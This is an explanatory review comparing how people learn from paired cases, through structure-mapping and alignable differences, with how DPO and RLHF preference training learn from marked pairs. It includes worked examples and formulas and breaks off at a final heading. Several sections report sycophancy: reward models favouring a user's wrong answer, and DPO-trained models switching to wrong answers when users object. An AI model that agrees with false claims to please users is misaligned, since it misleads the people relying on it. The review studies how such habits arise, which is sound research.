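# Which comparison pairs teach a distinction that generalizes: evidence from human learning and from preference training of language models

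## Learning from pairs, in people and in language models

A comparison pair is two cases presented together so that a learner can learn from their similarities or differences. For example, a radiology instructor might show a scan of a broken wrist next to a scan of a healthy one. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for decades. In *Analogy*, an encyclopedia survey, Gentner (2025) reports that middle school students learned algebra better when they explicitly compared worked problems. Developers of language models also use pairs. They take two responses to the same prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model to make responses like that one more likely.

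Any such pair is ambiguous. The two scans differ in the fracture, but they also come from different patients, perhaps from different machines, and one is probably darker than the other. The label "broken" under one of them could equally refer to any of these differences. A student can usually tell which one is meant, because they already know roughly what a fracture is and can ask if in doubt. Comparison also helps. According to Gentner, people match two cases part by part, and differences between corresponding parts then tend to "pop out". But when people search their memory for an earlier case that might help with a new one, they mostly recall cases that only look similar.

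The ambiguity is harder to resolve with language models, because in standard preference training the trainer supplies only the label. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a rater who prefers a cautious answer to a medical question, one that admits uncertainty, over a shorter answer that omits a critical caveat. The choice doesn't show how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers the same rater would have picked. More choices of the same kind may not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different scoring rules explain the same set of preferences, whatever its size, so an irrelevant property can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

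### From a marked pair to a changed model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as better. Trainers like this format because comparing responses is easier than grading them. In Zhao's example, a rater may not know whether a response deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate.

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any response. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned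 model.

The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between the responses' scores. If the gap is zero, the rater is equally likely to pick either response, and if it is 2, the rater picks the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The scores have no absolute meaning, since adding ten points to every response to a given prompt would leave these probabilities unchanged.

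Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities can stand in for the score: a response counts as high-scoring to the extent that training has made it more likely than it was at the outset. Putting this substitute into the Bradley-Terry formula gives direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the language model on the pairs directly by minimizing this loss:

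$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response marked as better (w for winner), and $y_l$ is the other response (l for loser). The model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to response $y$ after prompt $x$. A frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage, assigns it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The fraction therefore measures how much more or less likely training has made a response, and its logarithm, the shift $s(y)$, is zero if nothing has changed. The factor $\beta$ sets how much a given shift counts. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs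 in the set, and the minus sign makes the loss low when the fit is good.

Before training, both shifts are zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so the loss on a pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

The formula uses only the probabilities of two whole strings of text, with no term for truth, length or tone. Any change to the model that raises the first probability relative to the second lowers the loss.

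DPO is in regular use. The open model OLMo 3, for example, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). Its DPO stage uses 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, a large model wrote every preferred response and a much smaller model wrote every rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from the output of 23 models. So "marked as better" often has little to do with a person reading two answers, and in the first group it means only that the larger model wrote the response.

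### Intended features and surface cues

The intended feature is the property that the teacher or trainer wants the learner to judge by. A surface cue is a property that goes with the right answer in training but does not make it right. Research papers also call the first a core or causal feature and the second a spurious one. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, illustrate the distinction with a thought experiment. If the surface cue changes while the intended feature stays fixed, the preference should stay the same. This must describe the standard the trainer means to apply, because surface cues can influence the raters themselves. Moya and colleagues give the example of annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses of equal quality.

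Researchers have studied length more than any other cue. Length is a reasonable hint of quality at first, because short answers often leave out something that matters, but it becomes a problem once a model produces length for its own sake. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length (roughly 170 to 180 words on average) and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. A reward model that tracks correctness should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The oldest model did no better than chance when the two answers were about the same length, but it scored the padded correct answers above the wrong ones at a high rate. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training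 data against a preference for length, had the opposite bias and scored correct answers lower when they were long.

The other standard cue is agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly. The five models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

Agreement is the more awkward of the two cues because it is often right, as when a user states a true fact. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the responses in three well-known sets of human preferences by how far each endorsed the user's claim. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap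 was often largest where the user's claim was valid. These results support a weaker conclusion than the common one that raters simply like flattery. But the researchers note that a set full of valid claims can reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a broader link between agreement and reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe how a reward model may then learn the heuristic "agreement is good", and how a language model optimized against it may agree with false claims more than it did before.

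The cue does not even have to be visible in a pair. Blank and colleagues asked models factual multiple-choice questions, objected to correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. OLMo 3 switched 12% of the time before the DPO stage and 32% after it. The researchers searched the DPO data for examples of a model giving in to such an objection and found none.

Surface cues also tend to change together. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length while training a small model by reinforcement learning, its responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended questions.

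We can tell whether a learner has picked up the intended feature or a surface cue only by testing it on cases where the two no longer go together. Generalization beyond the training data means judging such cases correctly; psychologists call the human counterpart transfer. Moya and colleagues tested this by training a small Llama model to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but during training, irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size also matched the right choice almost perfectly. According to *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a plain-language account of the work, the trained model chose correctly on 92% of new pairs in which the irrelevant details still matched the right choice. Accuracy dropped to 74% when those details carried no information and to 64% when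 they favored the worse hotel. The model had evidently learned something about price and distance, or the last figure would have been far below half, but it had also learned to rely on the irrelevant details.

### One false date, four pairs

Suppose a user writes that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 and asks in which month. The Wall fell in November 1989. One reply corrects the year and another accepts it, and the trainer wants the model to value accuracy. The trainer also decides how much the two replies differ in length, warmth and layout. This one exchange can produce four quite different pairs.

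| Pair | Reply A | Reply B | Marked as better | Lessons that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989." | "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1991." | A | Be accurate; contradict the user |
| Everything differs | "Good question! It was November 1989, not 1991. Here are the key dates:" and a bulleted timeline | "November 1991." | A | Be accurate; contradict the user; write more; be warm; use lists |
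| Tie | "November 1989, not 1991." | "What a moment to ask about! The Wall fell in November 1989, though, and plenty of people put it in 1991." | Each equally often | Length and warmth do not decide |
| Attractive but worse | "November 1989." | "Good question! It was November 1991. Here are the key dates:" and a bulleted timeline | A | Be accurate; contradict the user; write less; be curt |

A near miss is a case that falls outside a category because of one crucial difference and otherwise matches a member. The first pair is as close to that as two sentences can be, but it is still ambiguous because the accurate reply is also the one that contradicts the user. A model that learned to contradict people would fit the label as well as one that learned to be accurate. Rewording the replies won't fix this, so the trainer needs a second prompt in which the user has the year right.

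Pairs that differ in everything are probably the most common kind in practice, because they result when a strong model writes one reply and a weak model writes the other. The label on such a pair could reflect accuracy or nearly any other habit of the stronger model. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) describes a real case close to the false-date example. Yamamoto and Kawahara wanted a model to answer factual questions about documents it had already absorbed, so they marked a reference answer as better and the model's own answer as worse. In about two thirds of the pairs, the two answers agreed on the facts and differed only in format, wordiness and phrasing, so those pairs taught style rather than accuracy. Standard DPO on this data did not improve accuracy.

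Pairs like those two thirds would have been harmless, and perhaps useful, if their labels had been balanced. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in surface cues such as length or warmth. A trainer who includes ties marks each side as better equally often, so that neither cue predicts the winner. Someone still has to judge whether the two responses are equally good, and a nervous student might get more out of the friendlier reply about the Wall.

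In the last pair, the worse reply looks better on the surface. *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* calls such data "aimed preferences", because the trainer picks a cue and sets the label against it. This works only for cues the trainer can name and measure. It can also overshoot, leaving the model averse to the cue rather than indifferent to it. The newer reward models that mark down long correct answers look like an example of this fault.

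Research on human comparison gives some reason to favor the near miss. If differences between matching parts stand out, a person who reads two sentences that differ only in the year will notice the difference at once, and will also know that years in history are true or false while bullet points are a matter of taste. In DPO training, the model's probabilities for the same two sentences enter a loss. Zhao warns that obviously bad rejected responses may teach a model about format and little about subtle truthfulness, while pairs that are too similar make labels noisy and expensive. Does research on how people learn from contrasts predict which of these four pairs will teach a model to value accuracy?

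## How people compare two cases

The most developed account of human comparison is structure-mapping theory, which Gentner proposed in 1983 to explain analogy. In *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, Gentner and Markman (1997) also apply it to ordinary similarity. They argue that a traveler comparing a hotel with a motel is doing much the same thing as Johannes Kepler did when he compared the power that moves the planets with light. Both match parts that play the same role in the two cases, which psychologists call structural alignment.

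### Matching parts by role

In the theory, a person represents a case as objects, attributes of objects (striped, large), relations between objects (above, chases) and relations between relations, as when one event causes another. Two people may represent the same case differently, so predicting the result of a comparison requires knowing how the person currently represents both cases.

*Structural Alignment in Comparison* (Gentner and Markman, 1994) uses two drawings to illustrate how people match the parts of two cases. The left drawing has a striped circle above a checked square, and also a triangle. The right drawing has a striped square above a checked circle. A person could match by shape, pairing circle with circle and square with square, or by position, pairing the circle on the left with the square on the right because both are on top.

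Two constraints limit the possible matches. One-to-one mapping allows each element at most one counterpart, so the left-hand circle cannot correspond to both the circle and the square on the right. Parallel connectivity requires that if two relations match, the things they relate also match. So a person who matches "above" with "above" must also match the upper shape with the upper shape and the lower with the lower.

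Usually more than one match satisfies both constraints. People then tend to prefer the one that preserves the largest and deepest system of connected relations, a preference that Gentner calls systematicity. This preference explains why so many true similarities never come to mind. A spider's web and a fishing net both trap prey by staying still while it enters, so these similarities are connected. Both are also smaller than the Taj Mahal, but nothing else about them depends on that. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) conclude more generally in *Respects for Similarity* that comparing two things helps determine the respects in which they count as similar.

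Gentner and two computer scientists, Brian Falkenhainer and Kenneth Forbus, turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine. It takes two structured descriptions and works in three stages. Lovett, Sagi and colleagues (2009) describe these stages in *Modeling Perceptual Similarity as Analogy Resolves the Paradox of Difference Detection*.

1. The program matches every attribute or relation that occurs in both descriptions, without regard to consistency. With the two drawings, the striped circle on the left now has two partners: the other circle, which shares its shape, and the striped square, which shares its stripes.
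2. It gathers local matches that can hold together into clusters, called kernels.
3. It merges compatible kernels into between one and three overall mappings and scores each by the size and depth of the structure it preserves.

The Structure-Mapping Engine can compare two cases without being told the point of the comparison. Gentner and Markman give the example of Kepler's conjecture that the earth might move the moon just as the sun moves the earth. The program finds one mapping that matches the earth to itself, and another that matches the earth, which is moved by the sun, to the moon, which is moved by the earth. The second mapping scores higher because it preserves the causal relations.

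### What people get out of a comparison

Alignment makes the common structure more salient. According to Gentner, people may then keep it as an abstract schema, especially if someone names it.

People also use comparison to infer something about one case from the other. Suppose your friend's sarcasm makes her difficult to get along with, and her helpfulness wins her loyal friends. If you meet a sarcastic man, you will more readily guess that he is difficult than that he has loyal friends, because the sarcasm they share explains only the difficulty. Catherine Clement and Gentner tested this in 1991 with pairs of analogous stories. Readers predicted the fact whose cause appeared in both stories more than twice as often as another important fact whose cause appeared in only one. Such inferences are guesses, so people still have to check them.

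Comparison can also change how people describe the cases, a process psychologists call re-representation. For example, a person can match "Jupiter travels slower than Mercury" with "Jupiter's rate of motion is lower than Mercury's" by seeing that both express the same relation.

The theory's most important prediction for the design of pairs is that alignable differences should stand out, because people find them while matching the cases. Gentner and Markman use two pictures of a child looking at a pet, a snake in one and a fish in the other. The snake and the fish play the same role, so the difference between them is alignable. The first picture also contains a dog, which is a nonalignable difference because nothing in the second picture corresponds to it. The Engine detects an alignable difference where an inference from the first case to the second clashes with an inference in the opposite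 direction.

### The false date, aligned by hand

The two replies in the near-miss pair about the Berlin Wall align almost completely. Both state that an event happened at a certain time. Matching this relation pairs the Wall with the Wall, November with November, and 1989 with 1991. The year is therefore an alignable difference.

The two replies also differ in their stance toward the user's year, which one rejects and the other accepts. Aligning the two replies is not enough to determine whether the label rewards being accurate or contradicting the user.

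The differences in the pair where everything differs are harder to classify, but the scoring rules from the 1994 study help. Gentner and Markman counted a difference as alignable if someone contrasted two properties ("A hotel is expensive; a motel is cheap") or made an explicit comparison. They counted it as nonalignable if the person only said that something true of one thing was not true of the other ("You read a magazine, but you do not read a kitten").

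| Difference | Better reply | Worse reply | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1989 | 1991 | Alignable |
| Stance on the user's year | Rejects it | Accepts it | Alignable |
| Length | Several lines | Two words | Alignable, if the reader compares length at all |
| Greeting | "Good question!" | None | Nonalignable |
| Timeline | Bulleted list of dates | None | Nonalignable |

The last two rows depend on the reader. Gentner and Markman made an exception for absences that people represent explicitly, such as the missing roof of a convertible. Someone used to chatbots that open with praise might likewise notice when one doesn't.

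### Why similar pairs reveal more differences

An older account of similarity has no place for this sorting. Amos Tversky's contrast model, published in 1977, treats each thing as a set of features:

$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the features of things $a$ and $b$, the function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Similarity rises with the features that $a$ and $b$ share and falls with those that only one of them has. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, similarity also depends on the direction of the comparison. This fits Tversky's observation that people often find one thing more like another than the other way round. For example, they would rather say that a scanner is like a copy machine than the reverse. Structure-mapping theorists instead explain this by arguing that people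 carry inferences from the better-organized case to the other, and so want the better-organized case as the point of reference.

In a set of features, "gives the year as 1989" and "opens with a greeting" have the same status, because each is present in one reply and absent from the other. If shared and distinctive features are independent, people should also find differences more easily between things that differ more. Tversky's model allows this independence but does not require it, so evidence against independence does not refute the model.

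Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Splitting the Differences*, proposed instead that people find differences by aligning the two things. If so, differences should be easier to find in similar pairs. Gentner and Markman tested this in 1994 by giving 32 students a sheet with 40 pairs of words, half similar (like hotel and motel) and half dissimilar (like magazine and kitten). The students had five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest. The researchers built both kinds of pair from the same 80 words so that the words themselves could not explain the result. In a follow-up, 48 students each saw only one kind of pair.

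| Differences listed per student | Similar pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds on one sheet: alignable | 8.97 | 3.88 |
| Both kinds on one sheet: nonalignable | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| One kind per student: alignable | 15.63 | 11.54 |
| One kind per student: nonalignable | 2.79 | 2.25 |

In both experiments, students listed more differences for similar pairs, and nearly all of the extra differences were alignable. But the advantage fell from almost twice as many to about a third more when each student saw only one kind of pair. Part of the original result probably came from students turning to the similar pairs first.

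Students who saw both similar and dissimilar pairs also named a wider range of differences for the similar ones. Four types of difference, mainly function and category, made up 76% of the answers for dissimilar pairs, while the seven most common types for similar pairs made up only 62%. "Similar" things in these experiments share a lot of structure, but they can still differ in many ways. A hotel and a motel, for example, differ in price, height, location and length of stay. Anyone who wants a near miss, which differs in only one respect, therefore has to write it that way.

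*Structural Alignment and Linguistic Contrast Help Children Learn a Key Principle* (Zheng, Goldwater and Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment by Gentner and Virginia Gunn that makes it less likely that people are simply better at thinking about similar things. Participants saw 20 pairs of concepts, such as tree and child. Half of them had to name something the two had in common ("Both grow"), and the other half had to name a link between them (a child can climb a tree). Everyone then listed differences for these pairs and for 20 new ones. People who had looked for commonalities found more differences in the old pairs than in the new ones, while people who had looked for links found fewer. So the benefit came from having aligned the two concepts, not just from having seen them before.

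Alignable differences also weigh more than nonalignable ones in judgments of similarity. In 1996 Markman and Gentner showed people a drawing of an archer aiming at a target, along with two altered versions. In the first, the archer still aimed at the target, with a bird nearby. In the second, the archer aimed at the bird. People judged the first version more similar to the original. The position of the target also changed in this example, but Gentner and Markman note that another variant of the study avoids this problem.

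Lindemann and Markman reported a similar weighting in choices between options the same year. If this holds for the people who label preference pairs, then how well the two responses align affects the labels as well as what a human learner would make of the pair. A rater may give too little credit to a useful caveat in one response that has no counterpart in the other.

### Seeing that two things differ and saying how

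People can often tell that two things differ before they can say what the difference is. *What Difference Reveals About Similarity* (Sagi, Gentner and Lovett, 2012) reports four experiments in which people took longer to detect that two images differed when the images were similar than when they were dissimilar, but less time to state a difference.

Lovett and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind in 2009, with 53 students. Each picture contained five silhouettes in a frame. The two pictures in a pair had either similar or different layouts, and they shared either four objects or one. Twenty students decided whether the pictures were identical, and 33 typed a difference between them. The table shows average response times in seconds.

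| Layout | Objects shared | Judging "different" | Starting to name a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 4 of 5 | 1.67 | 3.93 |
| Similar | 1 of 5 | 1.24 | 4.06 |
| Different | 4 of 5 | 1.15 | 4.27 |
| Different | 1 of 5 | 1.11 | 4.19 |

When the pictures had a similar layout, people were slower to judge that they differed but faster to name a difference. The number of shared objects affected only the yes-or-no judgment. The stages of the Engine could explain these results. A person working the same way could answer "different" after finding few local matches, but would usually need the full mapping to name a difference. When the researchers ran the Engine on the same pictures, its count of local matches correlated with response times on the yes-or-no task (0.64 for configurations of objects and 0.54 for single objects). The score of its final mapping correlated negatively with naming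 times (−0.47), so better mappings went with faster answers.

The effect on naming times was small, about a quarter of a second out of four. The differences people named are more striking, although the analysis was preliminary and covered few answers. For one pair with a similar layout, 12 of 17 people contrasted the star in one picture with the plus sign that replaced it in the other. When the layout differed, only 4 of 14 gave any alignable difference, and none of them mentioned the star and the plus sign together.

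### The case against ignoring what has no counterpart

Estes and Hasson (2004), in *The importance of being nonalignable*, found that nonalignable differences mattered more than alignable ones, the reverse of what we would expect if alignable differences stand out. They showed people simple figures, such as a shaded square above an unshaded circle. One altered version changed a shape or the arrangement, which is an alignable difference. Another kept the original figure intact and added a triangle at the side, which is a nonalignable difference. People judged the version with the extra triangle to be less like the original.

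Jameson, Gentner and colleagues (2005), in *Clarifying the Role of Alignability in Similarity Comparisons*, replied that the number of objects can be an alignable difference, two in one figure and three in the other. They repeated the experiment with 37 students and asked them to explain their choices. The students again favored the figure with two objects, 76% of the time. Students who mentioned number were more likely to choose that figure, while those who mentioned the extra object tended to choose the figure with three. The researchers then gave 56 other students richer figures, with nine shapes in a grid. In 81% of choices, these students picked a version with an extra shape outside the grid over a version with one shape inside the grid replaced. Only one student mentioned number.

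The reply is convincing about these figures, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any addition changes a count or a size that people could compare. The grid experiment does not fully solve this, since a tenth shape is less noticeable than a third one whatever the structure. The false-date example raises the same problem. Under the theory, readers should mostly ignore the timeline because it has no counterpart in the two-word reply. But the timeline also makes one reply much longer than the other, and readers can compare the lengths.

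### Looking for differences can hide relations

A more recent objection concerns relations. In *Asymmetry in similarity and difference judgments results from asymmetry in the complexity*, Ichien, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked 184 students to compare a standard with two options. Some chose the option more similar to the standard, and others the more different one. For example, if the standard is *thorn : rose*, *finger : hand* has the same part-whole relation, while the words in *shrub : bush* are closer in meaning to those in the standard.

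On most trials these two kinds of similarity conflicted, as they do here. Students picked the option with the matching relation 61% of the time when asked which was more similar and 62% of the time when asked which was more different. If difference were the opposite of similarity, the two figures would add to about 100%. On trials where only the relation determined the correct answer, students judging similarity were right 81% of the time and students judging difference 69%. Where individual features determined it, both groups were right 84% of the time.

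Ichien and colleagues suggest that people understand "different" as "not the same", and that this negation takes effort. Relations also take more effort to process than features, so people give them less weight when looking for differences. Structure-mapping theorists had explained an earlier asymmetry of this kind by arguing that one option contained no clear relation, so its relational difference was nonalignable and people ignored it. That explanation fails for the new word pairs, which all had a clear relation. Ichien and colleagues also cite Estes and Hasson against structure-mapping theory but do not discuss the 2005 reply.

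A later experiment suggests a remedy, which is to have people spend time on each case before they choose. In *Cognitive complexity explains processing asymmetry in judgments of similarity versus difference*, Ichien, Lin and colleagues (2024) had 129 students read a short story and judge which of two others was more similar to it or more different from it. In one story, a hawk gives a hunter some feathers and the grateful hunter promises to leave hawks alone. One option had the same plot with different characters (a country sells computers to its attacker, who promises peace), and the other had similar characters but a different ending (an eagle gives away feathers and is shot anyway). When both options appeared at once, students chose by plot 61% of the time when judging similarity and 51% when judging difference. When they had to spend at least ten seconds on each story before choosing,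 the figures were 55% and 60%, and the gap was no longer statistically reliable.

These results do not contradict the listing experiments, because deciding which of two things is more different is not the same task as naming a difference. They do weaken the claim that people judge similarity and difference by the same process. They also suggest a risk for preference pairs. A person who looks for differences before reading each reply properly may notice length and warmth but miss accuracy, because accuracy is a relation between a reply and the world, while length and warmth are closer to features of the reply itself.

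### A prediction that an experiment could refute

The theory makes two predictions about the design of pairs. First, when a difference that matters, such as a wrong year, appears in a pair whose members otherwise match part by part, people should be more likely to name it and to use it when they judge new cases than when it appears in a pair whose members do not otherwise match. Second, if one member of the matching pair is given an addition that has no counterpart in the other, people should learn much the same as before.

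The claim about matching is better supported. In a museum study that Zheng and colleagues describe, children could tell which of two model buildings was stronger, but they reliably noticed why only when the buildings looked alike. The claim about additions is less certain after the exchange over extra shapes. To test it fairly, experimenters would have to decide in advance which differences count as alignable, perhaps by asking other people to list the differences and scoring their answers by the 1994 rules. Otherwise, they could explain away any effect of an added greeting or timeline as an effect of length.

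People who notice the right difference may still tie it too closely to the cases in which they saw it. *Spatial Alignment Facilitates Visual Comparison in Children* describes a trade-off in which similar cases are easier to align, but the structure people extract from them is more concrete. Less similar cases can support broader generalization if the learner manages to align them, and practice on similar cases can help with that. The most similar pair, though best for exposing a difference, may therefore not be the best for teaching people to recognize it elsewhere.

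## What preference training takes from a pair

When people compare two replies, they notice some differences and miss others, and structure-mapping theory is meant to predict which. Preference training has no equivalent of noticing. Its effects are easiest to see in a model that scores each reply by a weighted sum of features such as accuracy, length and warmth. Moya and colleagues base their theory on a model of this kind, which they call log-linear because the logarithm of a reply's probability equals the weighted sum plus a constant that is the same for every reply to a given prompt.

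### One pair, one update

Let $d$ be the list of differences between the two replies in a pair, feature by feature, with the loser's value subtracted from the winner's. Let $v$ be the list of changes in the weights since training began. The constant cancels out, so the DPO loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\, v \cdot d)$, where $v \cdot d$ means multiplying each difference by the change in its weight and adding up the results. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ then changes the weights like this:

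$$v \;\leftarrow\; v + \eta\,\beta\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta\, v\cdot d)\big]\,d$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong order. It starts at one half and approaches 0 as the model becomes confident of the right order, or 1 if it becomes confident of the wrong one. This probability affects only the length of the step. The step's direction is $d$, so each feature's weight changes in proportion to the pair's difference on that feature.

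If the better reply in the Berlin Wall pair where everything differs exceeds the worse one by 1 on accuracy, contradiction of the user, greeting and list, and by 3 on length, the first update raises the weight on length three times as much as the weight on accuracy. Each feature contributes its weight times its difference to the gap between the two replies' scores, so length accounts for 9 of every 13 points by which the update widens that gap, and accuracy for 1. A wider gap makes later updates smaller, so the difference in length also prevents most of the increase in accuracy's weight that the pair could otherwise have produced.

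The greeting is nonalignable for a human reader, but the weighted sum includes it like any other feature, much as Tversky's contrast model does. Its value is 1 in the better reply and 0 in the worse one, and that difference counts as much as the difference in accuracy.

Features that the two replies share cancel out in $d$. A near miss is therefore useful to this model too, but only because it leaves few other differences to learn from. Two long replies that share forty features and differ only in accuracy produce the same update as two fragments that share almost no features and differ only in accuracy, by the same amount. People, by contrast, should find the error more easily in the long replies.

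### What pretraining might supply in place of alignment

In DPO, the model processes each reply separately after the same prompt, and the training program then subtracts the results, so the model cannot match parts of one reply with parts of the other. Identical opening words have an effect similar to matching. A reply's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each predicted from the tokens before it. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" and "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1991" therefore have identical terms up to the year, and these terms cancel. If one reply opens with "Good question!", the terms no longer cancel exactly, although any reader could still match the two sentences.

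Beyond that, everything depends on the features, which come mostly from pretraining. If a pretrained network already represents "gets the date right" in much the same way across many replies, a single pair can teach something that carries over to other wordings. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how this happens in a reward model that computes its score from a network's hidden representation, the list of numbers that the network produces for a prompt and reply. They assumed that training changes only the final scoring layer. An update on one pair then changes the score of any other reply in proportion to

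$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{winner}} - h_{\text{loser}}),$$

where each $h$ is a hidden representation. "It came down in late 1989" gains if the network represents it as more like the winner than the loser, even if it shares few words with either.

Under the same assumption, Razin and colleagues found that changes in the score DPO derives from a model's own probabilities depend on the particular tokens as well as on the representations. Similar representations raise a new reply's score where it has the same token as the winner, but can lower it where the tokens differ. Training on one wording can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase.

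The experiment used four small language models and prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In every pair, one of four responses expressing agreement was preferred to one of four expressing disagreement. Both the reward models with a scoring layer and the DPO-style scores reached perfect accuracy on these responses. On paraphrases, the reward models with a scoring layer were still right every time, but the DPO-style scores were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the DPO-style scores ranked almost all the paraphrases in the wrong order.

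Eight stock responses are an extreme training set, but other tests used ordinary chat data and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the test responses, the reward models with a scoring layer again did better than the DPO-style scores, although both lost accuracy. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both, the DPO-style scores did as well or better.

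Pretrained representations can thus help a model apply a lesson from one wording to another, as alignment does for people. They help much less in determining which difference between the replies the model learns from. If the network represents length as clearly as accuracy, the overlap in the formula carries what it learned about both to new replies.

### Two routes to a surface cue

A training set contains many pairs, and their updates pull the weights in different directions. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO makes a single response more likely if its true win rate is higher than the win rate the model currently implies. In a log-linear model, many responses share the same few weights, so training can only find a compromise between the updates.

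Moya and colleagues calculate where the balance lies. Their main assumption is that the scaled score gaps $\beta\,v\cdot d$ stay small, so that $\sigma(z)$ is close to the straight line $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$. With one intended feature and one surface cue, the weight on the surface cue then settles at

$$v_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{C\,m_s - K\,m_c}{C\,S - K^2}$$

Here $m_c$ and $m_s$ are the average differences in the intended feature and the surface cue, where each difference is the value for the reply marked as better minus the value for the reply marked as worse. $C$ and $S$ are the averages of the squared differences, and $K$ is the average product of the two differences. With more features, matrices replace these numbers, but the same two terms remain.

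The researchers call the term $C\,m_s$ mean bias. If winners are longer than losers on average, length gains weight from the first update onward, even if length is unrelated to accuracy across the set.

They call the other term, $K\,m_c$, correlation leakage. It can give length, the surface cue, a weight even when winners and losers have the same average length. Suppose half the pairs have differences of 2 in accuracy and 1 in length, and the other half have differences of 1 and −1. The length differences average to zero, yet the model learns a negative weight on length, half the size of its weight on accuracy. If the raters are equally reliable on both kinds of pair, both should have the same score gap, and that requires a penalty on length. The name "leakage" is slightly misleading because the term has a minus sign. When a cue is more common among winners and also correlates with the intended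 feature, leakage partly offsets mean bias.

Under the resulting theorem, the surface cue "generically" ends up with a nonzero weight if $m_s$ or $K$ is nonzero, provided that no feature difference is an exact combination of the others.

### Three kinds of pair

Suppose raters ignore the surface cue and compare three equally common kinds of pair, with differences of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 0) in the intended feature and the surface cue. They pick the better reply 55% of the time for each kind, so the average marked difference is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 times the true difference. This gives $m_c = 0.4/3$, $m_s = 0.1/3$, $C = 2$ and $S = K = 1/3$. With $\beta = 1$, the surface weight is 0.08. Swapping the two features in the formula gives an intended weight of 0.12, so the ratio of intended to surface weight is 3 to 2.

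On the straight-line approximation, a reply that wins 55% of the time should score 0.2 higher than its rival, so the labels fit best if all three kinds of pair have a score gap of 0.2. The intended feature alone can't produce this, because it always makes the gap for (2, 0) twice the gap for (1, 0). Some weight on the surface cue improves the fit by raising the gap for (1, 1) separately.

Now suppose the raters are right 55% of the time when the intended difference is 1 and 60% of the time when it is 2. The best gap for (2, 0) is then 0.4. An intended weight of 0.2 and a surface weight of zero fit all three kinds of pair exactly.

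| Differences (intended, surface) | Best gap, 55% throughout | Fitted gap | Best gap, 55% or 60% | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The surface weight of 0.08 does no harm as long as the better reply has more of the cue. On a new pair with differences of (1, −1), the gap shrinks to 0.04, and the model still narrowly ranks the better reply higher. With differences of (1, −2), it ranks the worse reply higher.

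### What "generically" leaves out

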